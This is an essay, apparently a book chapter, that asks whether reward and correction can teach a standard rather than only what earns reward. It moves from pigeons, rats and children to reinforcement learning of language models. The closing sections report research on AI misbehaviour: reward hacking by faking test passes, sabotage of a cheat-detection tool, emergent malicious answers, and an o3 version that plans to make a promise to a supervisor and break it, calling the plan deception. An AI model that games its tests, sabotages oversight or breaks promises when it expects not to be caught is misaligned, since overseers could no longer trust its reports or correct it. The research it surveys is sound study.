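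Hampton's result is still notable, because few people would have guessed that a monkey could use the strength of its memory as a signal. Doing so is a modest kind of self-monitoring, however the monkey learned it. But knowing that you have forgotten is different from knowing that you may be mistaken. If a monkey has no memory of the picture, it has no answer to doubt. It would presumably still take the test if its memory were clear but false.

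In a 2008 experiment by Adam Kepecs and colleagues, rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right according to which was stronger. A correct choice brought water after a delay, but the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial. They gave up more often after a wrong choice, although nothing outside them had yet shown that it was wrong. This is a real version of the imaginary pigeon with an extra key to press after a bad peck, and it leaves open the same question of whether the animal thinks it made a mistake or just expects no reward. Kepecs and colleagues could explain the behaviour by how far the smell lay from the rat's own dividing line between the odours, and the rat's brain could compute that distance without the idea of a mistake.

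### Would Davidson have to give way?

The philosopher Colin Allen thinks that experiments of this sort can provide evidence of concepts. In "Animal Concepts Revisited" (1999), he proposes that we have good reason to credit an animal with a concept of some kind of thing, X, if three conditions hold:

1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some things that aren't Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in discriminating them.
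3. It can learn to discriminate them better because it can detect those errors.

Allen offers these as grounds for attributing a concept, but doesn't claim that every concept must satisfy them. They don't require the animal to have language or beliefs about beliefs. They also fit the idea that an animal with a concept of X partly understands the difference between what an X is and what the animal has so far treated as an X.

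Whether an animal meets the three conditions depends on what "detect" means. Turner and Wasserman's model sorts patches, registers when an outcome differs from its prediction, and sorts better as a result. If that counts as detecting an error, the model meets all three conditions, and so does any animal that learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Allen clearly wants more. A natural way to strengthen the second condition is to require that the animal detect the error before any outcome reveals it, and detect it as an error about the X, whether or not food is at stake. The rats that gave up waiting meet the first half of that requirement, but nobody has shown that they meet the second. The experiment also didn't test whether catching their mistakes made them better at sorting smells.

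Hans-Johann Glock, a German philosopher, argues that animals can have concepts without language. In "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000) and later papers, he treats a concept as an ability to classify things, not merely to respond to them differently. He thinks an animal can have this ability if it chooses deliberately between options, and that we can attribute thoughts to animals if those thoughts are simple enough to show in their behaviour. A dog's behaviour can show that it thinks the cat is up the oak, but not that it thinks the cat will come down next Wednesday. Glock agrees with Davidson that our words describe animals' thoughts poorly.

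Glock rejects Davidson's claim that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Suppose Malcolm's dog is barking up the oak, sees the cat in the maple, and runs over to bark up the maple instead. On Glock's view, the dog has found that the cat isn't where the dog thought it was. Its thoughts are about the cat, and it needn't have any about its own state of mind. Davidson's argument about the coin had the same gap between finding that something isn't as you thought and having thoughts about your own belief. Glock's account makes it quite likely that Hampton's monkeys, who weigh one option against another, have some simple concepts. It is less clear that a hungry pigeon pecking at slides is choosing anything. But Glock requires less of a believer than Davidson does, so an animal could have all the concepts Glock allows it and still not know what a mistake is.

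None of these experiments meets Davidson's condition, because in each the animal could have behaved as it did by keeping track of what would happen, what it needed or how well it remembered, without thinking that it had judged something wrongly.

An animal would come closer to showing that it has a concept if it corrected its own mistakes without being trained to. Suppose a monkey that has learned to sort pictures of cows and bulls sees an animal half hidden by a hedge and presses the key for "cow". When the hedge slides away and there is no udder, the monkey presses "bull", though it has never been rewarded for changing an answer. From then on it tries to look behind the hedge before choosing, and it does the same with pictures of fruit hidden by leaves. Davidson counted this kind of unprompted change as evidence that a child has a concept.

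He could accept that the monkey had the idea of error. He would then have to give up the claim that only creatures with language have beliefs, which rested on a step he had admitted he couldn't prove. He could still keep the premise that anything that makes judgements must know it can be wrong. He could also keep his claim about reward, because training alone might not explain why this monkey looked behind the hedge and a pigeon wouldn't.

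Davidson could also say that the monkey had only shifted from one response to another as the picture changed. But then a child who did exactly the same without speaking would get no credit for it either, and only a child's talk of udders and hedges would make the difference. No experiment on a speechless animal could then count against him. Yet he had already granted that Arthur, the superdog, would have beliefs if the dog really was surprised.

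## How do people learn from reward, correction and explanation?

People, unlike pigeons, can tell experimenters what they think a reward was for. In 1955 the American psychologist Joel Greenspoon described an experiment in which students said whatever words came to mind, while he murmured "mm-hmm" after each plural noun. They began to say more plurals, although few could explain afterwards why he had murmured. Many psychologists concluded that reward can change what adults do without their understanding why.

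Don Dulany, another American psychologist, questioned people more closely in a similar experiment. Some had decided they were supposed to keep naming one kind of thing. Someone who said "emeralds" and heard a murmur might go on to "rubies" and "diamonds", and hear two more. She didn't know the murmurs were for plurals, but she was deliberately following her own rule, which happened to produce them. The murmurs fitted both rules, just as the pigeon's grain fitted both "V-shaped" and "fewer strokes than a W", but unlike the pigeon, she could say which rule she had in mind.

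### Does reward work on adults who don't understand it?

William Brewer reviewed conditioning experiments with adults in "There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans" (1974). He accepted that the experiments change people's behaviour but denied that the change is automatic. In a letter he had sent to his department with a draft of the review (*Dear Colleague*, September 29, 1972), he argued that even the simplest conditioning must be explained by awareness and expectancy.

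Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people are told what to expect. Suppose a mild shock regularly follows a light, and a person's palms begin to sweat when the light comes on. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the sweating should fade only over a series of lights without shocks, as the dog's wariness of the sofa faded over ten visits. But if the experimenter announces that there will be no more shocks, much of the sweating usually stops at once. People also start to sweat at a light if someone merely tells them it signals a shock.

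Words don't always remove the fear for good. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020) told people before a series of trials that they would get no more shocks, and for some of them also took off the electrode that had delivered the shocks. The instructions made both sweating and startle responses fade faster. But when the participants returned 24 hours later, the instructions had hardly any effect on how much of the fear came back. Perhaps some of the fear had never depended on what people believed, or perhaps they weren't sure that the previous day's instructions still applied.

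In *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009), Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond defended a general theory of this kind, in which people learn what follows what by forming beliefs that can be true or false, such as "the light means a shock", rather than by automatically strengthening links between ideas. Even blocking, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains neatly, may come from reasoning in people. Suppose a patient gets a rash after eating shrimps, and the same rash after eating shrimps with nuts. This is a good reason to think the nuts are harmless, but only if two allergens together would have made the rash worse. Lovibond and others found that people more readily judge the nuts harmless when they have learned that allergens add up. That information shouldn't affect an automatic link between nuts and rashes.

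Later research on fear mostly supports Mitchell and his colleagues. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (Mertens and Engelhard, 2020) examined 41 studies of whether people can learn to fear a signal without knowing what it signals. Studies with better methods were less likely to conclude that they can, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. It is also hard to establish that somebody is unaware. In one experiment, eight out of ten people counted as unaware by the researchers' criterion, but only four did by another reasonable one. Because many experimenters avoid long runs of shocks, people can also partly predict the next shock from the last trial without recognising the signal.

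In *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (Pavlov, Menger and colleagues, 2026), 81 people heard the names of animals and clothes, each followed by a vibration on one hand. For a given person, animals might be paired with the left hand and clothes with the right. Whenever the vibration came on the wrong hand, a loud noise followed. In interviews afterwards, 50 people could describe this rule and 31 couldn't, and only the first group's brain activity showed signs of learning to expect the noise. But the two groups' brain activity had already differed before the noises were introduced, so closer attention may have produced both the learning and the ability to describe the rule.

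Some evidence, however, suggests that people can learn from unpleasant outcomes without being able to say what they learned. In *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms*, participants who couldn't report which signal came before something unpleasant still distinguished it from the safe signal, though less well than those who could. They may have learned without awareness, or they may have had trouble putting what they knew into words.

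The results for reward are similar. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn to win money by responding to symbols they couldn't consciously see. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to repeat the experiment. FORRT's replication database lists the replication as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

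Habits might be different, since people seem to carry them out without thinking. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025), people practised responding to four symbols for 400 trials. Two symbols led to an ice cream that earned a point if taken, and the other two led to one that people should pass up because taking it lost a point. The experimenters then changed which ice creams were worth taking, so the practised response was wrong for half the symbols. When the 75 participants in the final sample could see the symbols, they often slipped into their old responses. When the symbols were masked so that people weren't aware of seeing them, accuracy fell to chance and the habit had no detectable influence. So a habit seems to need a trigger that the person consciously sees, but this doesn't show that the person must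 also know what the reward depends on.

### Sweating when you don't expect a shock

McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and Propositions*, agree that people reason about rewards and shocks, but think that people also have an automatic learning process like the one in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Some of their best evidence is an effect Pierre Perruchet described in 1985. In one version, the same picture appears on every trial, and a shock follows it half the time. After several shocks in a row, people think another is less likely, like gamblers who believe red is due after a run of black. But their palms sweat more. After several trials without a shock, they think a shock is more likely, but sweat less.

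The sweating changes as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. If the association starts at 0.5 and αβ is 0.2, three shocks in a row raise it to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.744, while three trials without a shock lower it to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. Mitchell and his colleagues concede that this effect is among the best evidence for two processes. The sweating might instead occur because recent shocks leave people jumpy, whatever is on the screen, but the original version of the effect, in which a puff of air makes people blink, has held up under additional controls.

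McLaren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people learned to press one key for a green and another for a slightly brighter green. Participants who could state the rule did better as the greens became more extreme, because a very dark green is easy to tell from a very bright one. The other participants, who sorted by trained habit, did better than chance only with greens slightly more extreme than those they had trained on, and did worse with the most extreme ones. Pigeons show a similar pattern.

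If people do have a separate automatic process, it seems to produce roughly what Davidson thought training produces. A person gains a tendency to sweat or press a key, which can go against what she thinks. The two camps may also be closer than they seem. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009), a commentary on Mitchell and colleagues, argues that reasoning needs some basis and that a network of links could plausibly provide it. On that view, people do reason about rewards, but they might have gained the ability to reason through learning by association.

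If Brewer and Mitchell are mostly right, reward teaches adults because they interpret it. The student who hears "mm-hmm" wonders what she did to earn it, and can test a guess with her next word. She already had the idea of a wrong answer, so her success is poor evidence that reward can give someone a first concept. She could also learn what the reward depends on without recognising a standard. If she discovers that plurals earn an "mm-hmm", she may think that plurals are the correct answers, or only that the experimenter likes them.

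### Telling a puppet that it is wrong

Small children have had much less time to learn the idea of a correct answer. In *The early development of the normative mind*, Paulus and Schmidt describe an older view that children follow norms because they rely on adults' authority and fear punishment. An experimenter can test whether children see more than that in a rule by letting somebody else break it. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) used a puppet called Max to do this.

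In their first study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds watched an adult use a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter, which she called "daxing". She also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Max then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally possible, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Three-year-olds often objected with remarks such as "It does not go like this!" when tilting was a mistake, but rarely otherwise. Two-year-olds also objected more when it was a mistake, but mainly with commands like "Take the stick!", which might only express what the child wanted.

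Those children could have been repeating what the adult had taught them about tilting. In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which they threw a block as a die and, if it landed blue side up, put a block through a hole in a wall. Max then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. He did the same thing each time, but beforehand he had said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The children protested far more when he had said he was joining the game. A simpler version with 24 two-year-olds gave a similar result, though again they didn't use words like "right" and "wrong".

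Max's building was the same in both conditions, so a dislike of building can't explain the protests. The children might have been annoyed that he didn't do what he had announced, although "It does not go like this!" is an odd way to express that. Silence is also hard to interpret. Before the main tasks, Max made practical blunders such as forgetting a tool he needed, and children who had intervened then were more likely to protest later, so some of the quiet ones may have been shy. A child who tells Max that he is wrong evidently has some idea that an action can be wrong, but her protest doesn't show that she can think this of her own judgements.

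Brinck (2014) objects in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* that the rules that define a game aren't social norms, because people negotiate norms as they interact. That may limit what we can learn about manners or morals from daxing, a made-up game. The objection matters less to the question of whether a child can recognise a standard, because the game has one too.

Children may find standards even where nobody has taught one. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. An adult did something with no obvious point, such as pulling an object towards herself with a branch. Some children saw her demonstrate it to them. Others saw a stranger at the next table do it on purpose, or do it by accident and say "Oops!" A puppet then achieved much the same result in a different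 way. In the second experiment, the objects were junk that the adult had just pulled out of a rubbish bag, laughing. Each child had four chances to protest, and this is how many they used on average:

| | Shown to the child | Stranger, on purpose | Stranger, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Second experiment (junk) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds readily take a single deliberate action as the way something should be done. However, the numbers are small, and the score for children's responses to a puppet includes "He does it differently!" and silent demonstrations as well as "You should not do it this way!" A child who only wanted the puppet to copy the adult could have scored just as highly.

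If they are right, these children seem to recognise a standard that nobody had in mind, while the dog gives no clear sign of recognising any standard, even though its owner has one in mind. It would then be easier to teach children through reward and correction, because they would only have to learn which standard applies, not that there is such a thing as a standard.

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, taught infants a simple game-like action and found signs of them correcting others well before the age of three. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues reported in 2022 that children aged five to eight in eight societies intervened when a partner broke the rule they had learned for sorting blocks, so such protests aren't limited to German nurseries or to experiments with puppets. But an eighteen-month-old has already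 heard "no" many times, so none of these studies can show whether children would look for standards if nobody had ever corrected them.

### Would it still be wrong if nobody minded?

Davidson thought that fear of punishment, by itself, could teach someone only that other people dislike what she does, not that it is wrong. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children questions that separate these two ideas, such as whether it would be all right to hit someone if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it.

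In a study published in 1981, Judith Smetana showed 44 children aged from two and a half to nearly five pictures of misbehaviour at nursery school and asked whether it would be wrong without a rule. Children tended to say that hitting another child or taking her apple would still be wrong. They were more willing to accept skipping show-and-tell, or putting a toy away in the wrong place, if no rule forbade it. Rakoczy and colleagues cite several other studies in which young children regarded conventional rules as easier to change than moral ones. Turiel and Donna Weston asked children aged five to eleven about a school that let pupils hit each other and another that let them go without clothes. Most thought that a school could allow nakedness but not hitting.

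If a child had learned only what gets her into trouble, we would expect her to say that hitting is fine at a school where nobody minds it. The dog was in the same situation on its evenings with the easygoing friend, but the child can consider it without having been there. A child who says that hitting would still be wrong might be repeating a trained phrase. Adults are more likely to say "You hurt him" about hitting and "We don't do that here" about a toy in the wrong place, and a child could learn to repeat the difference. But it is less plausible that anyone has taught her what to say about an imaginary school, and children often explain their answers by saying that hitting hurts. Smetana and her colleagues later found that abused and neglected preschoolers drew much the same distinction as other children, although their experience of punishment had presumably been very different.

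Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and others have questioned how sharply people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They found that many adults thought it more acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a sailor three hundred years ago than today. This counts against the claim that people judge every harmful act without regard to custom or authority. Davidson's point about punishment requires only that a person can think an act wrong without expecting anyone to object to it, and many four-year-olds apparently can.

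### Threats and reasons

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that children's moral development depends partly on how their parents correct them. He contrasted "power assertion", which includes threats, force and taking away privileges, with "induction", in which a parent points out how the child's action affected someone else. In a 1967 study of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds with Herbert Saltzstein, children whose mothers relied on induction tended to show more guilt about wrongdoing and to judge it less by whether someone would be caught. Children whose mothers used more power assertion tended to show the opposite. The pattern was fairly clear in middle-class families but weak in working-class ones. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that children whose parents used more induction were also more helpful to others, and that the children's empathy seemed to explain the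 connection.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Parents may explain more to children who already listen, and threaten the ones who don't. Parents who give reasons may also be warmer, or may pass on a calm temperament through their genes.

Experimenters can give children short lessons, though they can't assign children to parents. In the 1960s Ross Parke sounded a buzzer when young schoolboys reached for attractive toys, and also gave some of them a reason, such as that a toy might break. When he left them alone with the toys, the boys who had heard a reason touched them less. The buzzer's loudness and timing also mattered less for these boys. Jonathan Freedman told boys that it was wrong to play with a toy robot, and threatened some severely and others mildly. Several weeks later, a different adult let them play with whatever they liked. About two thirds of the severely threatened boys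 played with the robot, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

Many of the severely threatened boys may have learned mainly about the man who threatened them, who was no longer there. The reason Parke gave, that the toy might break, also concerned a bad consequence, like the loud buzzer, but a toy can break whether or not an adult is watching. Hoffman's inductions likewise direct a child's attention to the person she hurt, who is still hurt when her parents are out of the room. So even a child who cares only about consequences has a reason to behave well when she won't get caught.

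Explanations work only on children who can follow them. Parke found that three-year-olds were more likely to leave a toy alone when told it was fragile than when told it belonged to another child. The ownership reason worked better with five-year-olds. "It's hers" appeals to a standard, so it can't serve as a reason for a child who doesn't yet understand ownership.

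## Do AI systems trained by reward learn the standard or only what earned reward?

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text. In much of that text, people justify, criticise and correct what they and others do. Before anyone has rewarded it for anything, the model can therefore write a page on why nobody should take another child's toy, while "It's hers" means little to a three-year-old who doesn't yet understand ownership. Developers then usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well and lowers that of outputs that score badly. At this stage the model is less like Herrnstein's pigeons than like the student who hears "mm-hmm", because it already has many ways to describe what a reward might be for, whether or not it has concepts in Davidson's sense.

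### What a reward changes

Suppose developers ask a model for a program and run some tests on what it writes. A program that passes scores 1, and any other scores 0. In the basic method, called a policy gradient, they then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes:

change in parameters = η × A × (the direction that makes this output more probable)

Here η sets the size of the step. A, the advantage, is the score minus the average score for such attempts, so this method, like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, compares an outcome with a kind of expectation. The direction depends only on the model, the request and what the model wrote, and the score enters only through A, which multiplies it. A score of 1 from a careful reviewer therefore produces the same change as a score of 1 from a coin toss, and neither score includes the reason the program deserved it.

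The model can pass by writing a program that does the job or one that quits at once with the signal that testing software treats as success. Suppose that at first it does each of these 10 per cent of the time and fails the other 80 per cent. The average score is 0.2, so A is 0.8 for passing by either route and −0.2 for failing. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has one adjustable number for each kind of output, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers, and that η is 5. On average, each number changes by η × probability × A. This is 5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.4 for either way of passing and 5 × 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.8 for failing.

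| | Does the job | Passes by the trick | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After one update | 22.7% | 22.7% | 54.6% |
| After two updates | 42.1% | 42.1% | 15.8% |

The model soon passes most of the time, but half of its passes are fake. If the trick had started out twice as common as honest work, at 10 per cent against 5, the first update would have made it about two and a half times as common as honest work, because the model would have tried the trick more often and so earned more rewards for it.

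Real models don't have a separate number for each kind of output, but something like this calculation works for them too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product, borrowed from population genetics, to predict how behaviours would spread during one language model's reinforcement learning. In each round of training, a behaviour gains in proportion to how often it occurs times its average advantage, which is how much better it scores than the alternatives. Advantage and starting frequency together predicted the outcome better than starting frequency did alone.

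The update also strengthens everything the model wrote on the way to its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and if that reasoning includes "the tests only check the exit signal", a pass makes both this thought and the trick more likely next time. A pass strengthens bad reasoning as much as good reasoning if both end in the right answer. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training in which a program checks only the final answer. Models trained this way sometimes drift into odd or apparently nonsensical language in their written reasoning. Koller proved that this kind of training does not limit how far the language can drift, whereas training on examples does.

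### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, is the classic demonstration that earning reward in training doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. The researchers trained agents, small neural networks whose only input was the screen, to play a video game called CoinRun. An agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right of the level, past monsters and pits. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agents often avoided the hazards as skilfully as before but ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end without it.

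The agents had evidently learned something closer to "get to the end" than to "get the coin". Every reward in training had been consistent with both, just as the pigeon's grain was consistent with both the shape and the number of strokes. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they mostly chose the gem. They had followed colour rather than shape, though training had not favoured either.

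In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This change separates seeking the coin from seeking the end of the level, but it doesn't rule out other goals that fit the rewards. An agent that reaches the coin every time might still have learned to seek round yellow objects rather than coins. CoinRun agents also can't represent what the experimenters wanted separately from what earned reward, so one can't ask which of the two they cared about, as one can with a language model, though the answer may not be reliable.

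### Rewards that carry no information

If the update contains no explanation of why an output was good, much of what training achieves must come from the model itself. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues tested how much by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random scores. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the scores were based on correct answers.

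The model could not have learned which answers were correct from those scores. Under the policy-gradient formula, random scores should have no effect on average, since every output is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to a limit in the training method that stops any single update from changing an output's probability too much. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, an output with a probability of 0.1 can't go above 0.12 in one step, but an output with a probability of 0.9 can reach 1. The limit therefore holds back rare outputs more than common ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. This model tended to solve problems by writing computer code, and this happened to work well for it even though nothing ran the code. It did this in about 65 per cent of its answers before training and over 90 per cent afterwards. When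 Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random scores no longer gave a reliable gain. Most models from other developers didn't improve with random scores.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that the model had already seen the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem from the same set, and more than half the time it reproduced the rest word for word. It never did so with problems published after it was built. They then generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen, and on these only training with accurate scores improved its performance.

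On either explanation, a model's accuracy can rise a lot without the model getting any information about what makes an answer correct. A rise under accurate scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a standard, unless someone has also tested the same model with random scores. The results on fresh arithmetic problems show that accurate scores can teach a model something that random scores can't. But the accurate scores only showed which answers were right, and the model had to find what those answers had in common.

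Researchers also dispute whether reward training ever adds abilities. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), in which Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both were given a few hundred.

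For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises one to 60 per cent and lowers the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the original. With 256 attempts, the original solves each problem with a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent, while the trained model never solves the second. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce.

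But success within 256 attempts is a lenient test of whether a model can solve a problem. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, blind guessing will hit it at least once in 256 tries about 92 per cent of the time. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that, with longer training, a model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed however often it tried.

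The question is hard to settle with a commercial model because nobody knows exactly what its training text contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built an artificial world of symbols and rules for rewriting them, so that they knew everything the model had seen and could check each step it took. They first trained the model on chains of simple steps, then rewarded only correct final answers, and it went on to solve problems they had held back. Koller's work also assumes that reward can produce behaviour that nobody could draw out of the original model. The strange language appeared in that kind of behaviour, not on tasks the model could already do in some form.

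Reward probably adds abilities in some conditions, but this is weaker evidence of grasping a standard than it may seem, since a pigeon that learns to sort striped patches has gained an ability too. If Koller is right, the model's written reasons are hardest for people to follow where its abilities depend most on reward. The model may be using its own shorthand, so it could still have reasons. But nobody rewarded it for having reasons that another reader could accept or dispute, and according to Sellars and Verheggen, having such reasons is much of what makes a response a judgement.

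### The same conduct under another description

If what a model learns depends so heavily on what it brings to training, it might also depend on how the model interprets the task. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. On a selection of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave human beings. The original model gave none.

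In a control experiment, the assistant gave the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples gave almost no malicious answers. The same conduct can therefore teach a model quite different things, depending on whether the assistant was betraying the user or helping them. The training used examples and no rewards, so the experiment doesn't directly show what reward does.

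Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found the same with rewards, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, including the early exit from the example above, then rewarded it for passing tests that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

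In another version, the model's instructions during training included a line stating that the shortcuts were acceptable. The model cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases and earned its rewards as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The policy-gradient formula allows this, because the direction of the change depends on the request as well as the output. If the instructions invite shortcuts, an obliging assistant would take them, so training needs to change little except how obliging the model is. If they don't, taking a shortcut is cheating, and making it more probable may strengthen other behaviour typical of cheats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the corresponding effect for good conduct in Anthropic's later work. Training on examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour more when the instructions in those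 examples had told the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals. Behaving well despite such an instruction takes a bigger change than behaving well without it.

These models respond to the difference between breaking a rule and doing what somebody has permitted. Turiel tested children on much the same difference when he asked whether hitting would be all right if the teacher allowed it. The models could grasp the standard, but a simpler explanation is that in the text they learned from, people who secretly plant security holes also tend to say vicious things, and people who teach security classes don't. A model could pick up that pattern as the pigeons picked up features of the background, without judging that planting the hole was wrong. Whether the model grasps the standard or only follows the pattern, it didn't learn to do so from the reward, which was the same in both versions of MacDiarmid's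 experiment. It could already do so before the training began.

Permission may also work less well than it first appears to. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models trained with permission still generalised badly, but showed the bad behaviour only when something in the prompt triggered it.

### The grader and the developer

A model that knows something about how developers train it can also recognise that a reward is a mark from a grader, and may then learn to work out what the grader will reward. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, distinguishes this from cheating. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he describes a model that sees how to fake a pass, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes an honest program instead. The model does what its developers intended, but not for the reasons they intended.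 Its score can't reveal this difference, because a model that simply aimed to write a good program would have scored the same.

To test whether a model had learned the standard or only what earned reward, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what it believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained the model to predict them. One copy of the model got documents in which the grader rewards one way of building a list in the programming language Python and users prefer another way that does the same job. A second copy got documents with these preferences swapped. None of the documents described how a model behaved, so neither copy could imitate a described model.

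The documents had to give two parties opposed preferences because an earlier, simpler design had failed. In that design, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favoured a certain style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must want it to follow the law. When the two parties' preferences are opposed, a model can't please one by following the other. As a check, the researchers used the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right party in most cases but was unreliable for the model trained to please users.

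They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a single training run, which included plenty of reward for getting tasks right and no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on coding style. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between users, the leadership and European law, with no grader involved.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The first three rows below show the behaviour expected of three simple kinds of model, and the last two show how often the o3 versions broke the promise.

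| | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Follows the leadership | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Keeps promises whoever approves | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Early version of o3 | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| Late version of o3 | 87% broken | 9% broken |

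The late version comes close to the first row. Anyone who saw only its behaviour in the right-hand column would have thought it very honest. It had learned to keep its word when it believed that doing so would raise its score, much as the dog stayed off the sofa when the owner was in the room.

The comparison with the dog breaks down in one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked out as a clear example. The late version recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It works out that the grader will probably just run the tests, decides to make the promise and break it, and describes its own plan as deception. The dog gave no sign of thinking about the rule it broke, but this model could state the standard, identify its plan as a violation and carry it out anyway. The model could already describe a promise, so reward had not failed to teach it what one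 is. The early and late versions differed in how much weight that description had against an expected score.

People who understand promises perfectly well still break them for money, so feeling a pull to keep promises is too strict a test of whether such a model grasps the standard. The transcript doesn't show whether the model judged its plan to be deceptive or wrote "deception" because the word often follows plans of that kind.

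Training a model to cheat also seems to strengthen a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the documents about coding style. Neither model had ever earned reward for its style of building lists. In the first, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, switching the grader's preference shifted the choice of style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before Redwood's training. In the second, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

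The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reward training, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too little knowledge of graders. The method may also have missed an effect, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make it work and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, the safest conclusion is that reward training has made a model follow its grader at least once.

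There is a theoretical reason to expect models to learn to work out what the grader wants more often as developers train them on more kinds of task. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each with its own shortcut. On each kind, a model tries the shortcut in 10 per cent of its attempts, and in 1 per cent it works out what the grader wants and does that. Assume that both approaches have the same advantage, A. After one round of training on each kind, each shortcut has gained 0.1 × A, from its own round. The general approach has gained 0.01 × A in each of the 100 rounds, for a total of A, which is ten times as much as any shortcut even though it started out ten times rarer.

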